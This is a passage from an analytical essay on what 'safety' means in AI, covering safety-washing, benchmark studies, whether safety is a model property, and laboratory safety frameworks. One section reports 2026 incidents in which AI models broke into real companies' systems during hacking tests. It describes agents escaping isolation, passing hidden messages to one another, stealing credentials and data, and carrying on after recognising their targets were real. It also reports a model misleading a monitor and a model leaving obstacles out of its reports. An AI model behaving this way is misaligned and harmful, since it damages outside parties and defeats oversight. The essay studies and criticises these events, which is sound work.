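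Finally, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that once developers had cut the word off from its history, others could easily dismiss it. They quote a February 2025 speech in which JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said that building would win it, and gave reliable power plants as one example. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of the discipline he was mocking. That is a good retort, but the speech is weak evidence about cause, because Vance might have dismissed safety even if the laboratories had kept to the engineers' definition.

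Khlaaf repeated the charge in an August 2026 interview on an American news programme, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, saying that AI companies were "reinventing safety". She said that engineers ask whether a system is reliable, accurate, fit for its purpose and performs as intended, so that it harms nobody, whereas companies ask whether their models are autonomous, have intentions or are conscious. Her list for engineers was looser than her 2023 paper, in which she said that safety does not mean performing as intended. Leveson would not accept reliability as a test of safety either. Such looseness is understandable in a live interview, but if a specialist can mix these meanings, a company's press office can probably do so unintentionally.

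### Safety-washing

Critics also accuse companies of safety-washing, which means misleading people into thinking a product, company or project does more for safety than it does. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018, so Scholl may have popularized the term rather than invented it.

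Scholl modelled it on greenwashing. His opening example was a California butterfly reserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. He expected that as alignment research attracted more money and attention, more people would exaggerate how much their projects helped. One company had recently set out to train models to operate all kinds of other software and had called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed the project would do more harm than good, though he admitted he hadn't spoken to anyone at the company.

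People can engage in this kind of washing without lying. Scholl thought that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. Safety-washing is also harder to prove than greenwashing by an oil company, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a refinery's emissions, while people disagree about how to measure AI safety. Someone who accuses a company of safety-washing may therefore only mean that it works on the wrong kind of safety.

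Dobbe applied the term "safety-washing" to governments as well as companies. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, he wrote that the British summit at Bletchley Park looked increasingly like safety-washing, with world leaders lending it legitimacy. He argued that the companies' methods, such as training a model on human feedback, had little to do with safety engineering and offered only a "safety veneer".

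Dobbe then compared OpenAI with the Peanut Corporation of America. When the company's peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive ordered staff to retest them until a result came back negative. Nine people died, and the chief executive was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Dobbe's evidence against OpenAI concerns copyright disputes, lobbying, the treatment of workers and secrecy over energy use. This might be discreditable, but it doesn't include a failed safety test that OpenAI hid. Dobbe says only that nobody should be surprised if companies hide one.

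### Safety tests that track general ability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, replied to Scholl's post by recommending a questionnaire in which researchers would explain how their work reduced the risk of extinction. Two years later, he and his colleagues tried to measure the problem in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "safetywashing" in a more technical sense, to mean presenting a general improvement in AI's abilities as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

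They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most. This sum, which they used as each model's capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on each safety test.

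They measured the agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models with no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1).

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. With a correlation that high, someone who knew the ability ranking could roughly predict the safety ranking without running the safety test.

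| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
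| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to general ability. A company could raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model. Scores for jailbreak resistance did not rise with ability, so the study gives no reason to dismiss OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra as merely a measure of general ability.

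The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time, while another's is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so anyone who used the Brier score to compare the models' calibration would wrongly report a large improvement. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

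A test can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with ability. A hospital assistant that knows more medicine should propose fewer wrong doses. Ren and colleagues accept that a valuable property can improve with ability, but they object to calling this separate progress on safety and to having safety researchers work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. Khlaaf and Dobbe have a different complaint, which would apply even to a test with no correlation, because its results would still give a hospital no information about its own ward.

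Later studies support much of this, with complications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. Tests labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with tests of ability than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal tests were an exception. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

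One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies give when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ as a safety result when BBQ's makers had included that part only for comparison.

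A weak model can also look safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that someone could judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B scored best, though it was one of the weakest on a test of science. On R-Judge, which asks models to say whether records of an agent's work are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models.

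Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about all such correlations. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 when they used 18 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better but still not many, and several came from the same developers.

"Safety" may not be a single property that a test can measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety tests and finds that one underlying trait explains only 47% of the variation, while three explain 77%. One of the three is strictness about refusing, and strict models also refuse more harmless requests. Scores on TruthfulQA are almost unrelated to this strictness. A company that wants to call its new model safer can therefore choose among scores that measure different things.

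### Whether the meaning changed

The evidence that meanings have changed is strongest for technical phrases such as "red-teaming", which had a fairly definite meaning in security that can be compared with the laboratories' use. A change is harder to show for "safety". The laboratories took the word from engineering, where its meaning was settled, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that researchers have reached no consensus on what belongs to AI safety. The laboratories therefore did not overturn a settled meaning within their own field.

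Companies were not the first to do this, either. Yampolskiy and Fox's paper on "safety engineering" came out three years before OpenAI existed, and Wikipedia's article *AI safety* dates Yampolskiy's phrase "AI safety engineering" to a conference in 2011. The worry itself is older, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces its history to Alan Turing. A LessWrong post, *ai risk was not invented by ai ceos to hype their companies*, makes the same point from personal experience. Its author had been close since at least 2009 to people who worried about AI and had no chatbot to sell.

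This weakens the simple claim that companies took over the word. It is less of a problem for Khlaaf and Myers West, who also blame AI safety organisations. If anything, it supports their argument, because a researcher who called the design of friendly superintelligence "safety engineering" was borrowing the engineers' term for work they did not do.

The laboratories' use of "safety" for refusals and content rules probably has another origin. It may come from the trust and safety teams that Nelson mentioned to Albergotti, which deal with problems such as abuse and fraud at technology companies. When the product became a program that writes text, "safety" was an obvious name for rules about text. A company could have adopted this usage without considering what the word means to engineers who work on railways or reactors.

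### Whether companies gain

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how the wording of leading generative AI companies' public safety statements establishes authority and responsibility. They concluded that it strengthens the companies' legitimacy. A close reading can show how a document's wording could influence people's beliefs, but not whether it does. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give some officials a report stating that a model has a "safety case" and others the same report in plain words, then compare how willing each group was to approve the model.

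Even without one, companies very likely gain something. A developer can run a refusal test on its own computers and train the next model to do better. Meeting the engineers' definition would take far more work, much of it in hospitals and factories that the developer does not run. The protective function for a single chemical reactor needed about 6,000 tests without a failure, and those tests were only part of what the standard required.

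Researchers as well as companies gain from safety-washing. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it comes about, only the first of which has to do with selling a product: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to regard whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

The word also has disadvantages for companies. It leads people to ask what could go wrong, and a regulator who takes it in the engineers' sense may ask for evidence that the developer doesn't have.

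### Whether they intend to mislead

Khlaaf and Myers West are not consistent about intent. In one passage they say that developers have weakened safety principles "purposely or inadvertently". In others they say that developers "intend to signal compliance" with established standards through their claims and terms. Their evidence is mostly a comparison of definitions, which cannot show whether developers meant to signal compliance or simply did not know the engineering standards.

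Ignorance has been a less plausible excuse since 2023, when Khlaaf, whom OpenAI had employed, published her objections. A company that keeps using "safety case" in its own sense after safety engineers have complained is at least careless about how those engineers will read it. That doesn't make the company deceitful, though, and it has a reasonable defence if it explains its meaning in the same document.

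The companies' best reply is that they publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that people would find Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the next version was more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports. A company that cared only about looking safe would have withheld these findings. But outsiders can't tell what else OpenAI left out, so the disclosures show that it doesn't hide every bad finding, but it could still be reporting selectively.

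Khlaaf thinks that even an embarrassing disclosure can serve a company. In the Democracy Now! interview, she complained that people described AI models that had recently carried out cyberattacks during tests as acting of their own will, when companies had told them to attack and had run them in insecure environments. In her view, this language shifts the blame from the company to the machine. She is right that the company remains responsible, but a model can exceed its instructions in a badly run test, and an honest report would have to include both points.

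Some of the sharpest criticism of AI companies comes from people who take the risk of human extinction seriously. Ren and colleagues complain that laboratories treat alignment with human preferences as safety research, even though the usual tests of it mostly measure how capable a model is. Khlaaf and Myers West also deny that alignment is safety, but they cite an article co-written by Hendrycks, one of Ren's co-authors, as an example of the arms-race thinking they oppose. The two groups agree that companies mislabel their work but disagree about what "safety" should mean, so a company that satisfied one group would probably still be safety-washing in the other's view.

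To prove intent, a critic would need to know what people inside a company believed when they chose their words. It would be enough to find an internal message stating that military buyers would mistake a "safety case" for the kind they already require, and that nobody should correct them. The chief executive of the Peanut Corporation ordered his staff to keep retesting. Neither Dobbe nor Khlaaf and Myers West cite anything comparable from an AI company.

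## Whether a model can be safe or unsafe apart from its use

Dobbe thinks safety is not something a model can have, because engineers can never design safety into a model alone. If that is right, a company could report its tests honestly and still be wrong to call a model safe.

### The two theses

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses a river metaphor to describe the two approaches. Downstream safety concerns a system where it is used, such as a self-driving car on roads with a known layout and speed limit. Upstream safety concerns a model before it has a particular application, and includes whether it can evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

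According to the system thesis, a claim that something is safe is incomplete unless it specifies a system, a use and the surroundings. On this view, "this model is safe" is neither true nor false by itself, just as "this town is to the north" is neither true nor false without a reference point.

According to the model thesis, a model has abilities and tendencies that persist across uses. If these make harm more likely in most uses, people can call the model less safe without specifying a use. Leveson's gun is safe only in some places, but a gun that fires when dropped is more dangerous almost anywhere than one that doesn't.

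The best-known statement of the system thesis is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. Their main argument is that a model lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email, for example, may contain only a reminder about a deadline and a link. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. To be sure of refusing to write phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

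They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. They also apply it to disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading stories increased reluctance to vaccinate 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a propagandist. They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, as email scanners are.

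The essay is mainly about misuse, a narrower subject than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking. They exclude reliance on faulty medical advice and say that studying models makes sense in that case, so a hospital that tested its AI assistant's knowledge of drugs would not be making the mistake they describe.

They also allow exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Their essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but they withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. They still think developers can reasonably block all nude images, because people lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. So a rule built into a model can be worth having even when the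 model lacks context, if wrong refusals do little harm.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model and sometimes in the system around it. This is sensible advice about where to put safeguards, but it doesn't address whether a model can be safe or unsafe apart from its use. Fitting better brake pads makes a car safer, yet a brake pad on a shelf is neither safe nor unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept Cullen's advice without giving up their thesis, since they say that aligning models is not useless.

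### Four answers from a hospital assistant

The two meanings of "safety" can lead to different verdicts on the hospital assistant's answers. In this table, the developer judges an answer by whether it breaks the developer's content rules, which is how OpenAI tests for harmful outputs, while the engineer judges it by whether a loss or one of the hospital's listed hazards follows.

| What happens | Developer's verdict | Engineer's verdict |
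|---|---|---|
| Someone at an unlocked screen asks for a fatal dose of a painkiller. The assistant supplies it, and the pharmacist blocks the order. | Unsafe, because the answer breaks the rules | No loss, but only one check stood between the patient and death |
| The assistant politely proposes a standard dose of gentamicin for a patient with failing kidneys, who receives it. | Safe, because doctors may ask about doses | Unsafe, because the patient has received the wrong dose |
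| The assistant refuses to discuss a drug, and treatment starts three hours late. | Safe but unhelpful | Unsafe, because a patient has gone without a drug they needed |
| The assistant proposes the right dose, and the patient recovers. | Safe | No loss |

The developer and the engineer reach different verdicts in the first three cases because the developer can judge an answer as soon as it appears, while the engineer has to trace its effect on the patient. A developer with a broader test might catch the wrong dose, unless it came from the out-of-date record. Under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, an assistant that often gave the wrong dose would be unsafe because it would be likely to cause harm.

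Safety engineers and AI laboratories agree on the correct dose, but neither would call the assistant safe just for giving it. An assistant that reads last night's record also gives the right dose whenever nothing has changed overnight.

The blocked order is the hardest case for the engineers' definition, because a danger can grow unnoticed while no loss occurs. Suppose the assistant's answers lead to ten dangerous orders a year and the pharmacist misses one in 100. A patient then receives a dangerous dose about once in ten years. In her Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf described automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. If the pharmacist came to trust the assistant and missed one order in ten, a patient would receive a dangerous dose about once a year, although the model had not changed. An engineer would therefore investigate the blocked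 order. The developer's verdict has an advantage, because a clinic with no pharmacist can also learn of the danger from it.

### When the user wants the harm

Hospital managers arrange the rest of the system to prevent a loss, and can add safeguards such as a pharmacist. Someone trying to make a weapon will not add such safeguards, because they are arranging the system to cause a loss. The developer's model is the only thing that all attackers who use it share, and it is often the only part of their work that the developer can control.

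Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the information is on the internet anyway, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it, where other people can intervene. This is a good argument as long as the model doesn't help with those steps too. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included requests for help in evading biological screening, the kind of outside defence Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on. If refusals stopped nine attackers in ten and screening stopped nine in ten of the rest, one in 100 would get through. If a model whose refusals failed also explained how to evade the screening, the figure could be closer to one in ten.

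They also point out that a developer can review a whole account more easily than a model can judge one request, because hundreds of questions reveal more about someone's purpose than one does. The developer still has control in that case, but exercises it outside the model. The example of the weapon maker is therefore a better argument for holding developers responsible than for locating safety in the model itself. Developers can't review accounts this way once they have published a model's weights, because people can run the model on their own computers.

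In 2024 they judged that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little cybersecurity risk, but that estimate is out of date. OpenAI's latest models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open models will soon have comparable abilities. Their method of comparing a model with what attackers already have would now show a greater risk.

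Models that act through tools make a stronger case for the model thesis than chatbots do. An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's answer harms someone only if a person acts on it. An agent can also collect some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks, for example by checking whether a computer it has reached belongs to a real company. Safety then depends heavily on how the agent responds to what it finds.

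### The break-ins during tests in 2026

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta entered outsiders' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Most of the tests involved Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff had invented a company as a target without noticing that the name matched a real internet domain. A misconfiguration had also left the test machines with internet access they should not have had.

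Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

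Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that the model did no damage and stopped after determining that the companies were real (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). It also reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and unnamed sources cited by Reuters said that the model had altered the victim's internal systems (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

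An OpenAI model attacked a real website in the same way. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI said that Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was more serious because OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI, agents that should have worked separately left messages for one another in a shared software store. They found a route to the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. They obtained credentials and some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network, though OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Most of the agents already had the flag they needed but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. The break-in did not improve their scores.

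### A reckless model or a faulty test

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that interpretation in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about being in a simulation. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The other is recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could do harm.

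Its main evidence comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original incident with changes to what the model could see. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same computer output without the task history, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

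In the Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf instead blamed the companies' insecure set-up and the task they had given the models, saying that "AI only does what we tell it to do". Some press coverage does use language that shifts the blame to the machine, as she complained. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the event "a significant security incident".

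Khlaaf is right about how the companies could have prevented most of the incidents. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic's prompts also did not list which systems the models could attack.

But different models given the same instructions behave differently, which they shouldn't if models only did what people told them to do. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The task and the surroundings were the same, so the difference must lie in the models. Khlaaf could answer that Anthropic's training produced the difference, which makes Anthropic responsible for it, but the models still differ.

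OpenAI instead changed the model's surroundings. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place, a model's tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is a much bigger effect than the drop from 80% to 30%, but the two companies used different tests, so the figures aren't closely comparable. Anthropic is also cautious about its 30% figure because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

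Google, unlike Anthropic, says that its incidents were not misalignment. Gemini did stop, while Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. But stopping once is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Anthropic's research model also stopped, yet it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that incident from various points. Three runs of Gemini are too few to show what it would normally do.

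### What the testers could have checked beforehand

A tester who used the engineers' definition would have started with the possible loss: people outside the test might lose data or control of their computers. The hazard was that a model instructed to attack could reach a machine whose owner had not agreed to it. To guard against this, the tester would have tried every route to the internet before starting, checked whether anyone owned the fictional company's name, listed the permitted targets in the prompt, and had someone watch the test who could stop it. In July Anthropic said several of these measures could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

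An engineer using STPA would also have examined how the companies worked together. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) takes a similar approach, raising questions about containment, detection and who may authorise weaker safeguards for a test. There was a similar gap within OpenAI, which says that one team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that team's observation was.

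A refusal score would not have helped the testers, who wanted the models to attack something. A tester who used the laboratories' broader meaning of "safety" could have checked what a model did when its task was impossible or its target looked real. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. OpenAI had records of 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, out of 898 in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Testers who knew that the models rarely gave up could have removed the impossible tasks or given the models an acceptable way to stop.

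Cutting off the internet would not have worked for every test. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models internet access so that they could work more like real attackers. It later found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the institute had told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. The institute needed both clearer rules and models that would follow them.

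In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had already tested the isolation, and the models broke through it using previously unknown flaws. To decide how strong the barriers should be, an engineer would have needed to know how well the models could hack, which the evaluation was meant to measure.

A fault inside a model can also cause a safeguard outside it to fail. After the incidents, Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well.

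## Who decides how much risk is acceptable: laboratory frameworks against the standards

In August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide whether to continue developing Astra, which seemed able to attack well-protected systems without human help. To guide that decision, OpenAI had a policy it had written itself, whereas a British nuclear operator can look up its regulator's numerical limits on risk.

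### How a frontier safety framework works

Researchers use the term "frontier safety framework" for a policy that ties a developer's safeguards to the dangerous abilities its models reach. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. In most of these frameworks, the company names the dangers, sets thresholds, tests its models, adds safeguards and decides whether to go ahead.

The laboratories' frameworks cover a short list of dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to meet laws in California and the European Union, also covers the manipulation of people and loss of human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research. None of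 these frameworks would cover a hospital assistant that occasionally proposed a wrong dose of gentamicin.

For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation.

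Some thresholds are hard to measure, and Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a measure called effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the speed would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

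To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests, which can sometimes rule it out. If they cannot, the company turns to experts, outside testers and more expensive trials. It treats each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

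OpenAI then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring software used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

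In the last step, a group of OpenAI's own staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections.

The framework affected what OpenAI did, since a threshold written in advance led to expensive delays. The safeguards were less settled than the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. In August 2026, the company was still defining its new security requirements, though it already had a model that needed them. By contrast, the engineers who protected the chemical reactor worked out how reliable the device had to be before anyone built it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite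 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave no figure for an acceptable level, but it originally committed to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures, a commitment quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

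In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

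Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must match them. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic fears, a close race with at least one careless competitor. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

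A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive", and argued that the company could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change to justify weakening their own frameworks.

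Anthropic's reasoning is respectable, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Nuclear operators do not face this dilemma, because a regulator holds all of them to the same limits. Anthropic would like something similar, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

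### The frameworks beside the standards

The frameworks and the functional safety standards differ on almost every point that matters to someone relying on them:

| | Functional safety standards | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assess | A protective function in a defined machine or plant | The company's models and their safeguards | A model and its safeguards |
| Harm that counts | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | Catastrophes, such as threats to human existence | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
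| Unit of risk | Dangerous failures per hour or per demand | None; the company argues that catastrophe is not significantly more likely | Tiers of ability, then a judgement about the remaining risk |
| Who sets the limit | Society, usually through laws and regulators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who checks | An independent assessor, and often a regulator | Its own staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Its own staff, with outside experts it invites |
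| What happens on failure | Engineers redesign the equipment before it enters service | The company discloses and justifies the risk, and delays in certain cases | The company does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk enough |

The biggest practical difference between the standards and the laboratory frameworks is the unit of risk. A safety integrity level limits how often a device may fail. A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do, which is not enough to work out how likely anyone is to do it. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of most of the harms it tracks, but its framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. Its figure of 50 deaths helps define which risks count. An attack that kills 60 people is a severe harm whether its probability is one in ten or one in ten million, and a reader cannot tell from the framework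 where between the two OpenAI would find the risk unacceptable.

The frameworks cover some dangers that functional safety standards largely leave to others. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models guard against thieves backed by powerful states and against their own staff, including the chief executive. A company that followed this advice would need controls that its own leaders could not bypass.

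### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore close much of the gap with existing practices. The exception is risk analysis and evaluation, where such a company would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition an outsider could measure.

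Stelling and colleagues chose demanding criteria because people may expect AI companies to offer as much assurance as other dangerous industries. They say that low scores may be natural when those industries have had decades of practice, so Anthropic's 34% is not a failure. Although that score is about twice the median, it does not mean that Anthropic is about twice as safe as the median company, because the study graded what companies had written down, not the quality of their measures or whether they kept their promises.

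The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. The new version might gain marks for its regular risk reports and rules on outside review, and lose some for making the promise to pause conditional.

Companies' written frameworks matter more now that governments have begun to rely on them. Stelling and colleagues note that in California a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Because the company writes the rules it can be fined for breaking, it has a reason to choose phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most of the frameworks that discussed serious steps such as a pause.

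### Chauncey Starr and the limits of expertise

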